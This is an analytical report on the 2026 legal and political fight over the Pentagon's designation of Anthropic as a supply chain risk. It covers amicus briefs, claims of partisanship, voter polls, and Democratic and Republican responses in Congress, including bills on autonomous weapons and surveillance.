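Joel Thayer, a lawyer and senior fellow at AFPI, filed an amicus brief on 23 April. It is the only one on the D.C. Circuit's docket that supports the government. Anthropic's supporters had filed fifteen the day before.

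Thayer argues that a company that becomes deeply involved in national security gives the government reason to worry simply by making its help conditional, according to *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026). Officials may then treat "uncertainty, conditionality, and private veto claims as serious supply-chain concerns." The argument does not depend on a kill switch or a poisoned model. Leigh Ann O'Neill, AFPI's chief legal affairs officer, also objected on grounds of fairness, saying that Anthropic had sold itself as indispensable to the country's future and could not then decide when the country may use Anthropic's technology to defend itself.

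AFPI restated the argument on 28 August, the day after Lin ruled for Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review by invoking national security, and accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. But he argued that a company cannot benefit from being built into military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations," and that its power to withhold or change the technology is a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

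Thayer's argument is stronger than Michael's because it doesn't require evidence of bad intent, which also makes it a better fit for § 4713 than for § 3252. But it would let the Pentagon call any limit it disliked a supply chain risk, a problem Endrias and Rozenshtein had already raised.

The argument is also strongest against a supplier that changes its terms once the military depends on it. O'Neill wrote that Anthropic "later objected to certain categories of use," but the two restrictions were there from the start, and the Pentagon, not Anthropic, asked for new terms. The uncertainty AFPI describes came mainly from disputes over what the restrictions covered and who could grant exceptions.

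### Why not simply end the contract?

Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it was not trying to force the Pentagon to buy from it. At the 19 May hearing, its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said the government could just not buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs, Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports.

Government lawyers answered that this would leave Anthropic in place as a subcontractor. This is probably their best reply, although Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memo. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed to a more ordinary remedy. Federal rules already stop contractors from giving subcontracts worth more than $45,000 to companies the government has suspended or debarred. But they exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include some versions of Claude. Debarment would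 also have required a separate procedure, with its own protections for the company.

The lawyers also played down the effects of the measures. *DOD Calls Anthropic's Supply Chain Risk Case Premature* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that they told the D.C. Circuit that the § 4713 designation was limited in scope and that Anthropic's request to suspend it was premature. They told Lin that the civilian agencies following Trump's order were doing "internal IT housekeeping." Agencies routinely change software, but Trump had also said that the government would never do business with Anthropic again.

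The widest measure announced on 27 February was Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, which Ball had called attempted corporate murder. The administration's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized the ban and argued that Hegseth therefore could not have meant it literally. They still would not agree to a court order blocking it.

### Six more months, and a deal that was "very close"

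Hegseth said Claude would stay in use for up to six more months to allow a "seamless transition" to another supplier. The government's first account of the risk was that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation. If so, keeping it through a war with Iran would have been reckless. The later account, that the danger lay in future versions, explains the delay better, because the Pentagon could keep the version it had tested and refuse any update. Michael also said the Pentagon was auditing the Anthropic software it already had.

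But the Pentagon could avoid this danger by refusing an update, so it was hardly urgent enough to justify skipping notice under § 4713. In April, Anthropic offered a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work, and the government became interested in it. According to news reports that month, the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. In the California case, government lawyers submitted no evidence explaining why agencies would work on such projects with a company that posed an intolerable risk.

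An email from Michael was even more awkward for the administration. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, declared under oath that he told the company on 4 March that the two sides were close to a deal. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes the email, sent that morning, in which Michael wrote that he had reviewed Anthropic's latest draft with his lawyers and "I think we are very close here." He appears to have attached new contract language, and he added that he was running out of time. His memo of 2 March had described Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat to national security, and Hegseth had signed the formal designations on 3 March. On 5 March, Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic "just couldn't get there."

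Michael attacked Heck as a witness, writing on X that she had attended only 20 minutes of four months of negotiations. His criticism of her does not explain an email he wrote himself. The government's lawyers had a better answer, arguing that if officials had wanted to punish Anthropic for its public statements, they would not have kept negotiating after it made them. And a new contract would have removed the danger if it lay in the old one, as Rozenshtein had imagined a government lawyer saying.

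But in a later brief, the lawyers wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter its model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights." If so, no agreement could have made Claude safe to use, including the deal Michael was trying to close on 4 March.

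## Was the fight partisan?

Michael and the government's lawyers presented the ban as a question of military control and reliability. Trump also presented it as a fight with the left. Several of Anthropic's leaders had supported Democrats, and the company had opposed parts of Trump's AI policy. But the administration knew most of this when it signed a contract with Anthropic in 2025, and some of the ban's sharpest critics were on the right. Politics probably made the dispute harder to settle, but it does not explain why the two sides clashed over the contract.

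### "Radical left" and "woke"

Newsquawk's *US President Trump says there will be a six month phase out* quotes Trump's post of 27 February, in which he wrote that the United States would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how its military fights. "Woke" is a mostly derogatory word for progressive views on race, gender and social justice. He added that the "Leftwing nut jobs" at Anthropic had tried to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution." Despite the political language, he accused the company only of insisting on its contract terms.

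Trump kept describing Anthropic as left-wing even as relations improved. On 21 April, four days after Amodei visited the White House, he told CNBC that Anthropic's people "tend to be on the left, radical left," but that "they're shaping up," according to Channels TV's *Trump hints at thaw with AI firm Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Trump Says US Will Get Along With Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026) calls the interview "a stark reversal in tone."

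In June, after the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic, Axios (2026) asked Trump whether the company or Amodei threatened national security. "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe," he said. He had left the G7 summit thinking Amodei was "nice" and "smart," and he said Amodei had responded "very quickly" to the government's concerns. Trump's view of the company seems to have depended more on how cooperative he found it than on what he thought of its politics.

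### The quarrels before 2026

Amodei's objections to Trump predate Anthropic. In a November 2018 Facebook post quoted by The Information, he called Trump "a serious and legitimate threat to the rule of law." Before the 2024 election, he urged people he knew to vote for Kamala Harris, and he compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" in a post he later deleted. In 2025, he stopped using two law firms that had made deals with the administration to avoid punishment.

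Anthropic also hired several Biden administration officials, including Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at the National Security Council; Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the government's AI Safety Institute; and Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* quotes an unnamed former Trump official who called the company "a safe haven for Biden officials" and accused it of campaigning against the Trump administration's policies while seeking federal contracts.

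Anthropic and the Trump administration had real policy disagreements. In 2025 Anthropic lobbied against a proposal in Trump's main budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times, and Congress dropped it. He also criticized Trump's approach to advanced chip exports. By September, Anthropic's rules on surveillance had caused friction over work for the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

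David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, counted Anthropic among the AI "doomers," people who in his view exaggerate the technology's dangers and want too much regulation. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials close to him had examined whether Claude was "woke AI." In October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a talk about where AI was heading, Sacks wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering."

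Regulatory capture means that a company gets the government to regulate in the company's own interest, for example through rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. A company of any politics could be accused of this. Amodei replied in a statement that rejected "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic, affirmed his support for American leadership in AI and for startups, and cited views he shared with Vice President JD Vance. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* described it as odd that he had to state such obvious positions. In January 2026 Hegseth denounced "woke AI" when he announced that the Pentagon would use Grok, the model from Musk's xAI, and news reports took this as a reference to Anthropic.

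Yet Anthropic and the administration worked together for much of 2025. Besides signing the agreements that summer, Anthropic supported the White House's AI Action Plan, and Amodei joined Trump at an energy event in Pittsburgh. The Washington Examiner pointed out that leaders of other AI companies had also clashed with the president. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had compared Trump to Hitler and given $200,000 to Biden's 2024 campaign before he decided that Trump could be "incredible for the country in many ways."

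The administration was evidently willing to overlook an executive's Democratic past, at least if he changed his tone. But OpenAI had also agreed to lawful use of its tools, so the comparison doesn't show how much Altman's praise mattered and how much his company's terms did.

Because of the dispute, 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment in Anthropic worth hundreds of millions of dollars. This was a private decision, not a government penalty. It also implies that the firm had been willing to consider investing that much when the company's politics were already well known.

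### Whose donations went to Democrats?

The $174 million in the Washington Examiner's headline covers gifts to Democrats by Anthropic's chief executive, board members and investors over "recent election cycles." The largest gifts it lists had little to do with the company. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, gave $38 million in 2024 to a super PAC supporting Harris. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates.) Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, gave more than $20 million before he joined Anthropic's board in May 2025. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave $5.6 million to Biden's 2020 campaign before he invested in Anthropic. Amodei gave about $214,000, or about 0.12 percent of the total.

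A more recent figure leaves out the investors. *Anthropic’s historic IPO will flood billions to Dems* (Moynihan, 2026), a New York Post opinion piece, cites a claim by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, that 99.8% of political donations by Anthropic's board, founders and employees have gone to Democrats. This cannot be right for all their giving through 2026, though it may be right for some earlier period. Tom Brown, one of the founders, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, according to *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026). For that gift alone to fit within the other 0.2%, the board, founders and employees together would have had to give at least $125 million, several times what Hastings and the staff are known to have given.

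Brown is a recent exception. Shultz found that Brown's few earlier donations had not gone to Republican candidates, and noted that the change coincided with Anthropic's attempts to win over the administration. Brown also gave $5,300 to Senator Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee, a donation that appears only in state records.

Donations from Anthropic's employees follow AI policy more closely than party. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, counts $5.29 million from them to political groups and candidates involved in the debate over AI. About $3.15 million of this went to Public First, which supports AI safeguards, and about $657,000 went to three Democratic candidates for Congress, Alex Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, checked federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 and found that Amodei and his employees had given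 to the same committees supporting Bores and federal AI regulation. OpenAI's employees also gave heavily to support Wiener, whose AI safety bill their bosses had opposed.

These records don't show what share of all the staff's donations goes to each party, because Transformer counts only AI-related giving. Federal filings also omit people who give less than $200 in total, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that employees donate as private citizens.

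Anthropic cannot legally give to candidates for federal office. It gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) describes the group as nonpartisan and says it works with Republicans, Democrats and independents. The company says the group may spend this money only on public education and policy, not on electing anyone. Employees have made 384 contributions totaling about $360,000 to AnthroPAC, the company's political action committee, which may support candidates directly.

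In July, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that Amodei had also given $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that promotes AI safeguards. In October, Anthropic was planning a program to advise 2028 presidential candidates "in both parties," according to *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026).

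So the administration could reasonably see Anthropic as an opponent on AI regulation, and its leaders and backers as mostly Democratic donors. But the larger donation totals include money from people who do not run the company, and some of the donations were made after the ban, so they cannot have caused it.

### Amodei's leaked memo

Amodei thought politics was behind the ban. In a memo to staff on 27 February, written within hours of Trump's and Hegseth's posts, he listed "the real reasons" the administration disliked Anthropic. *Anthropic's Poorly Timed Truth-Telling* (Newcomer, Weber and colleagues, 2026) quotes the passage. He wrote that Anthropic had not donated to Trump, while OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, had given a lot, and that it had not offered "dictator-style praise to Trump," as he said Altman had. He also wrote that Anthropic had supported AI regulation, told the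 truth about job losses and other AI issues, kept its red lines, and refused to go along with what he called "safety theater."

The first two reasons are about loyalty to Trump, but the rest are about AI policy and the contract, so even in Amodei's angriest account the feud is not purely partisan.

The memo reached the press on 4 March. People involved in the discussions told Semafor that, until then, the White House had been working on a way to calm the dispute. Newcomer and colleagues thought that Amodei was "obviously" right, but that his timing was terrible and the leak had apparently derailed the negotiations. Hegseth had signed the formal designations the day before, so the leak cannot have prompted them, but it may well have ended the last chance of reversing them. Michael had still thought a deal was very close on the morning of 4 March.

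Amodei apologized on 5 March "for the tone of the post," which he said did not reflect his "careful or considered views." He denied that Anthropic had leaked it and offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost while it changed systems. He did not say which of his five reasons he no longer believed. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman, apparently responding to the memo, said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. The Pentagon's statement that day did not mention politics. Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026) quotes a senior official who objected to a supplier "restricting the lawful use of a critical capability."

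Anthropic made a more cautious version of Amodei's claim in its October IPO filing. It warned investors that it might be "disproportionately or selectively targeted" because of its positions on AI safety, according to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026). The filing did not name Trump or his administration.

### Hegseth and Senator Rosen

Hegseth gave his own opinion of Amodei on 30 April under questioning by Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's official transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Budget Request* (2026). Rosen began by pointing out that Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, but the White House was reportedly helping agencies get around the decision and use Anthropic's technology. She then asked whether there would always be "a human in the loop when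 AI is used for lethal targeting decisions."

Hegseth answered by talking about Anthropic. He said its terms were like "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at." When Rosen tried to bring him back to the question, he added that Anthropic "is run by an ideological lunatic" who should not have sole power to decide what the military does. He did not name Amodei but almost certainly meant him. Rosen replied that she was asking about AI in general.

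She repeated the question several times. Hegseth said that "we follow the law, and humans make decisions," and that human involvement was part of the Pentagon's terms anyway. The committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, tried to settle the matter by saying, "So the answer is yes." Hegseth again said only that the Pentagon follows the law. Rosen told him she thought human control was "more important than following the law." He finally said, "AI is not making lethal decisions."

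That statement described current practice and made no commitment about the future. Rosen had cited a Pentagon directive that requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment," a looser standard than a human decision before every attack. Her question was therefore close to the one Anthropic had raised in its contract talks. By her account, interest in it crossed party lines, as Republican Senator Mike Rounds had asked Hegseth about it earlier in the same hearing.

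### A free-market case against the ban

Opposition on the right went beyond Ball's complaint about property rights. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, which calls itself nonpartisan and campaigns for free markets and limited government, filed an amicus brief in the D.C. Circuit on 22 April. The America First Policy Institute filed on the other side the next day.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) concedes that the Pentagon could have ended its contract because of Anthropic's views on surveillance, since a buyer has to consider what a supplier will let it do with a product, and the government need not pay for every point of view. But the foundation argues that the government cannot punish a company for its opinions by excluding it from unrelated work. It relies on a 2013 case about funding for international aid groups, in which the Supreme Court held that the government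 may set conditions for a program it funds but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside that program. By this reasoning, the government could deny Anthropic a weapons contract because of its views on autonomous weapons, but could not bar it from selling office software to the Treasury for the same reason.

The foundation took Trump's words as evidence that the ban was government-wide retaliation for speech he had labeled "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE." Its executive director, Ross Marchand, called this "illegal viewpoint discrimination plain and simple" in Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Watchdog Group Files Amicus Brief Blasting Illegal Federal Actions Against Anthropic* (2026). He warned that any company could end up on a blacklist for displeasing powerful officials.

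The foundation aimed its economic argument at conservatives. It wrote that the United States competes with China through private companies, while China relies on huge state-led investments. It argued that if officials exclude a leading supplier for its opinions, agencies lose the chance to buy the best product and taxpayers pay more for worse technology. The foundation pointed out that a grocery chain, a drug company and several financial firms had already become reluctant to work with Anthropic.

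It also argued that § 4713 did not cover the dispute. The law's definition of a supply chain risk begins with specific acts such as sabotage and "maliciously" introducing unwanted functions, then moves to broader language such as manipulating how a product operates. Courts often read general words at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before them. Read that way, § 4713 covers deliberate hostile acts, not terms a supplier has stated openly. The foundation warned that under a broader reading, a software company that collected performance data to find bugs might count as a risk. If the law covered every contract dispute, it would also give officials so little guidance that Congress might have unconstitutionally delegated its legislative power to them.

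The brief is weak in treating several measures as one. Much of its free-speech argument concerns Trump's order to all agencies, which Anthropic was fighting in California, but the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Pentagon's § 4713 designation. In June the foundation also filed a brief in the California case, which covered more of what it objected to. Judge Lin's findings on retaliation in that case are more relevant to the foundation's claim about motive than to its reading of § 4713.

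### What Democratic and Republican voters thought

On 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults online for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) found that 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Among those aware of it, 50% thought penalizing Anthropic would be government overreach that set a dangerous precedent, while 35% thought it necessary for national security. Republicans were closely divided, at 39% and 44% respectively.

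Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters online on 8–12 March, after the ban and the lawsuits had made the news. The pollsters told respondents that Anthropic's rules limit military uses of its technology "to prevent misuse," and that Hegseth had said AI companies have a duty to support national defense without conditions. *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports that 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth. Independents favored Anthropic by 60% to 17%, and voters from military families by 44% to 35%.

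The two parties agreed on the principle of human control, but not on the fight itself:

| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision before lethal force | Morning Consult | 81% | 81% |
| Technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products' use | Morning Consult | 73% | 65% |
| AI companies should be allowed to ban uses such as domestic surveillance | Morning Consult | 58% | 43% |
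| Penalizing Anthropic is overreach (people aware of the dispute) | Morning Consult | 57% | 39% |
| Sides with Anthropic over Hegseth | Change Research | 78% | 14% |

The polls in the last two rows sampled different groups and asked different questions, so they do not prove that Republicans turned against Anthropic within two weeks. Change Research also named Hegseth, which invited respondents to judge a member of Trump's cabinet as well as a policy. Its phrase "to prevent misuse" may have helped Anthropic, though evidently not among Republicans. One Republican respondent compared the company to a fork maker that forbids people to eat right-handed. Hegseth later made a similar comparison to Boeing.

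Republicans answered differently when asked about personal data. The advocacy group Demand Progress (2026) polled 1,251 likely voters online on 6–8 March. In that poll, 52% of Republicans and 66% of all voters said the government should not be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for analyzing Americans' personal data. Many Republicans thus seem to have agreed with one of Anthropic's two restrictions, even if they sided with Hegseth against the company.

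## What did members of Congress say and do?

Democrats in Congress condemned the ban as soon as Trump announced it, while most Republicans avoided taking a position. Republicans controlled both chambers, so Democrats could write letters and question witnesses but could not force anyone to answer or pass a bill alone. They made the most progress on the annual defense authorization bill, which sets military policy. In June, a Republican-led Senate committee accepted much of what they wanted on military AI, and a House committee considered a limit on designating American suppliers. Neither measure appears to have become law by early December.

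### Complaints before the deadline

In the last days of the talks, senators from both parties objected to how the Pentagon was conducting them. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican on the Armed Services Committee, asked, "Why in the hell are we having this discussion in public?" He then called the fight "sophomoric," according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight*. Tillis also thought Congress should weigh in if the Pentagon had a tool that could lead to mass surveillance.

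Democrats were more critical. Gary Peters of Michigan told Axios that the administration had signed a contract and was now trying to break it. Mark Kelly of Arizona accused the Pentagon of trying to "strong-arm" Anthropic into helping it spy on Americans, which he called unconstitutional. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan partly blamed her own colleagues, saying, "This is happening because Congress has not put clear limits" on AI in lethal weapons.

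Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, was "deeply disturbed" by reports that the Pentagon was trying to "bully" a company that had already been very useful to the intelligence agencies (Pietsch, 2026, *Anthropic, Pentagon Reports Are Disturbing, Sen. Warner Says*). Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* reports that Chris Coons of Delaware called on every Republican who believes in free enterprise to speak out. Hardly any did, and even Tillis complained mostly about the public quarrel.

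Two senior Republicans intervened privately, joined by two Democrats. Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the top Republican and Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to the Pentagon and Anthropic with Mitch McConnell and Chris Coons, who lead the subcommittee on defense spending. Axios broke the news on 27 February in *Top Senate defense leaders intervene in Pentagon-Anthropic AI dispute* (2026). The senators urged a settlement and asked the Pentagon to extend its deadline, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026), but the Pentagon did not extend it.

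The letter was a request for more time, not a show of support for Anthropic. Wicker had told Axios earlier that week that he expected the two sides to agree. He added, "If Anthropic doesn't choose to follow this business plan, there are other sources."

George Whitesides, a California Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, also wrote to Hegseth on 27 February and asked him to hold off on any decision. Michael had argued that a supplier that set its own limits was making policy Congress had never passed. Whitesides (2026) made nearly the opposite complaint, that the Pentagon should ask Congress if it needed more authority instead of using "brinkmanship with a single vendor." Hegseth went ahead that afternoon. In June, Whitesides offered the amendment that responded most directly to the ban.

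### Reactions on the day of the ban

Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and Ed Markey of Massachusetts sent Hegseth a longer letter the same day, before the deadline passed. They asked him to drop his threats, negotiate in good faith with all the Pentagon's AI suppliers and agree to enforceable safeguards, but this letter did not change his mind either. In the text, published in the Office of Senator Van Hollen's *Van Hollen, Markey Demand Hegseth Stop Pressure Campaign Against Anthropic*, the senators went beyond Amodei's worry about what AI could do with purchased data and wrote that the administration was already using surveillance "to chill speech and suppress dissent." They had sent other departments several letters about license plate readers, facial recognition and similar tools, and had received "practically no answers."

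After the ban became public, Coons compared it to the methods of Chinese leader Xi Jinping because it required companies to "embrace the party line" or lose their contracts. He predicted in *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (Office of Senator Coons, 2026) that the designation would "likely be thrown out in court, but the consequences will be lasting." His prediction about the courts was half right, since only the § 3252 designation lost in court.

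Warner said the attack on Anthropic might be a pretext for steering contracts to "a preferred vendor" whose model several agencies had found unsafe and unreliable. He didn't name the vendor, but he probably meant xAI. Officials considered its Grok model inferior to Claude, according to a New York Times report quoted by Common Dreams. Later events don't fit Warner's suspicion very well, since OpenAI announced a deal for classified systems that night and the Pentagon went on to sign up several other companies.

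Ted Lieu, a California congressman, asked whether Trump's phrase "radical left" applied to opposing mass surveillance of Americans. He called such opposition "the constitutional position." New Jersey's Democratic governor, Mikie Sherrill, responded to Trump's post by calling the order "yet another alarming attack by the president on a private company." She likewise said that asking for safeguards on military AI "isn't radical." A governor has no authority over federal contracts, and Sherrill announced no action by her state.

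### Questions for the Pentagon and its other suppliers

In March, Democrats began asking for documents and specific answers. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wrote to Hegseth and Altman on 23 March and gave both until 6 April to reply. She repeated the charge that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other. The most useful part of her letter to him was its list of questions, several of which concerned matters the courts later had to decide.

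The Office of Senator Warren (2026) asked what evidence supported the § 3252 designation, which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered, and why they were unavailable. As alternatives, Warren suggested ending the contract or using Claude only on unclassified systems. She requested the terms offered to Anthropic and OpenAI, to see whether the Pentagon had given one company what it refused the other. She also asked whether the Pentagon planned to change its directive on autonomous weapons.

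Warren also asked whether the Pentagon buys bulk data on Americans, such as location records, and whether it uses or plans to use AI to analyze them. Amodei had raised the same issue in February, and Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had been warning about it for years. In January 2024, Wyden released a letter in which the head of the National Security Agency acknowledged that the agency buys some records of Americans' internet use. The agency is part of the Pentagon, so Warren already had part of her answer, but how far the Pentagon wanted to use AI on such data remained unknown.

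In her letter to Altman, she questioned the wording of OpenAI's contract, which forbids "deliberate" surveillance of Americans. She asked whether the ban covers data the government collects incidentally, stores, and searches later. She also asked how OpenAI's staff would know that the Pentagon had violated a limit inside a classified system, and whether the company would then cut off its service.

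Two days later, the Democratic senators Warner, Coons, Kelly, Slotkin, Kirsten Gillibrand of New York and Tim Kaine of Virginia wrote to xAI, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. They requested answers by 3 April. According to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies’ Engagements* (2026), the senators asked which models the Pentagon had, whether anyone had trained or tested them for autonomous killing or bulk surveillance, and what limits the contracts contained. They also asked when a company would tell Congress about an unlawful use, and whether its contract would prevent it from doing so.

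Warner ended his letter with its most pointed question, asking each company whether its usage policy lets it "control, oversee, second-guess, impede, or intervene in" military decisions. The Pentagon had accused Anthropic of this, and Warner was now asking companies that had accepted the Pentagon's terms. The senators also responded to Michael's argument from democracy, agreeing that setting binding rules is ultimately Congress's job. But they thought it reasonable for suppliers to set limits until Congress acts.

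None of these letters seems to have drawn a public reply. The senators were in the minority, and a congressional letter is only a request unless a committee backs it with a subpoena. Some answers came out in other ways. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told the Senate that Claude's use in operations against Iran was "active right now," which answered two of Warren's questions. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, which answered another.

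### Kelly's exchange with Emil Michael

Hearings gave Democrats a better chance of getting an answer. Besides Rosen's questions to Hegseth on 30 April, the most revealing exchange was in a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, where Kelly confronted Michael with Davies's testimony. He asked how the Pentagon could leave Claude with troops in combat "one second longer" if it might be sabotaged or refuse a task in the middle of a fight. The Office of Senator Kelly's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Points Out Contradiction in Pentagon's Decision* gives the transcript.

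Michael said that after the designation the Pentagon had stopped accepting updates from Anthropic and "froze the code," so that nobody could change the model during a battle. Kelly replied that the version the troops were using therefore posed no risk. Michael disagreed, then said the terms still in force barred the Pentagon from using Claude to manage a battle, target an enemy's military infrastructure, direct the interception of a drone or develop weapons. He said those limits "could still be built into the code" and that the Pentagon was avoiding such uses.

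That would be a good reason to look for another supplier, especially as the Pentagon wanted to use the model for more and more tasks, but it is a weaker reason to call Anthropic a supply chain risk. His testimony about the frozen code also supports the view that a less intrusive measure was available, at least for the months when the military still needed Claude.

Michael also argued that Anthropic's refusal was unusual, since Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia and Google had all accepted lawful use. Kelly asked how many had done so after the break with Anthropic. "They were all after," Michael said. He denied that Anthropic's treatment had influenced them, but then said that "maybe" one company, OpenAI, had seen an opportunity. Kelly had no evidence that the others had acted out of fear, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the terms were reasonable if they had already seen the government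 punish a competitor.

### Why most Republicans stayed out

Few Republicans in Congress defended or criticized the ban. NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry as the Pentagon Cracks Down* found them reluctant to discuss Hegseth's decision when the formal designations arrived in early March. Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who sits on the Armed Services Committee, said he had been busy with other briefings and would not comment until he was fully briefed on the subject.

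Lack of information can explain a few days of silence, but probably not months. The ban put many Republicans in an awkward position because they had argued that the United States must beat China in AI and that regulation would slow the country down, and now a Republican administration was excluding one of the country's leading AI companies. Objecting would have meant opposing Trump on a military matter in an election year, on behalf of a company he had called "radical left." Their voters gave them little reason to object, since few Republicans in the Change Research poll sided with Anthropic.

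The members who did speak kept to the subject of China. Rob Wittman of Virginia, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that "we cannot afford to fall behind" as adversaries adopt AI, but he gave no opinion on Hegseth's decision. Brian Mast of Florida, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, came closer to criticizing it. He named Anthropic among the "amazing American companies" he wanted available to the government and said he did not want "to lose any capability," but he did not say whether the Pentagon should have accepted Anthropic's terms.

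Some Republicans also agreed with the Pentagon about who should decide. This became clear on 4 March, when the House Financial Services Committee considered a bill to renew the Defense Production Act. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents Silicon Valley, proposed an amendment that would have barred agencies from blacklisting a company for refusing to allow uses of its high-risk technology that could harm Americans.

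Liccardo accepted that the government could ignore Anthropic's advice or choose another supplier, but objected that it was punishing the company. The Pentagon's promise to follow the law did not reassure him because, he said in a speech, "there is no law" (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture*, 2026). He incorrectly said that the Pentagon had invoked the Defense Production Act, when Hegseth had only threatened to.

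The committee rejected the amendment 25 to 16, along party lines. Warren Davidson of Ohio called it "out of place" in a usually bipartisan bill, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). French Hill of Arkansas, the chairman, said the Act was for managing scarcity, and he worried about "undercutting all government authority." He added that defense purchases will always involve uses somebody dislikes, but that this doesn't make the government's conduct retaliatory.

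Hill was right that the amendment was an odd fit, because Hegseth acted against Anthropic under procurement laws. But his last point doesn't answer Liccardo, who had objected to the blacklisting, not the purchase. The same bill would restrict the power Hegseth had threatened to use. According to Liccardo, it would let the government put its own orders first only during declared national emergencies. Its sponsors introduced it on 25 February, a day after the ultimatum, so the dispute is unlikely to have prompted that change. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) sent the bill to the full House on 15 April.

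### Bills on autonomous weapons and surveillance

Several Democrats tried to turn Anthropic's two restrictions into law. Such a law would apply to every supplier, and the Pentagon could not remove the limits by renegotiating a contract. It would also meet Michael's objection that a private company should not make the rules.

Slotkin introduced the first of these bills, the AI Guardrails Act, on 17 March. She said that Congress was "behind" on AI and that the Pentagon was the place to start, according to the Office of Senator Slotkin's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026). Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported that Adam Schiff of California was already writing a bill on the same two subjects. He introduced it later. Kelly worked on another bill with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia.

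Gillibrand followed on 2 June with the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, which would require senior officials to approve the use of AI in the most dangerous applications, including lethal targeting and cyber operations, and to notify Congress. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon’s Use* (2026) describes a ban on "offensive" fully autonomous weapons. Responsible Statecraft points out that it would not restrict systems used for defense. That exception would cover Michael's best examples, the drone swarm and the incoming missiles, without requiring anyone to contact a supplier. Gillibrand had no cosponsors. Her office said she would offer parts of the bill as amendments to the defense authorization bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

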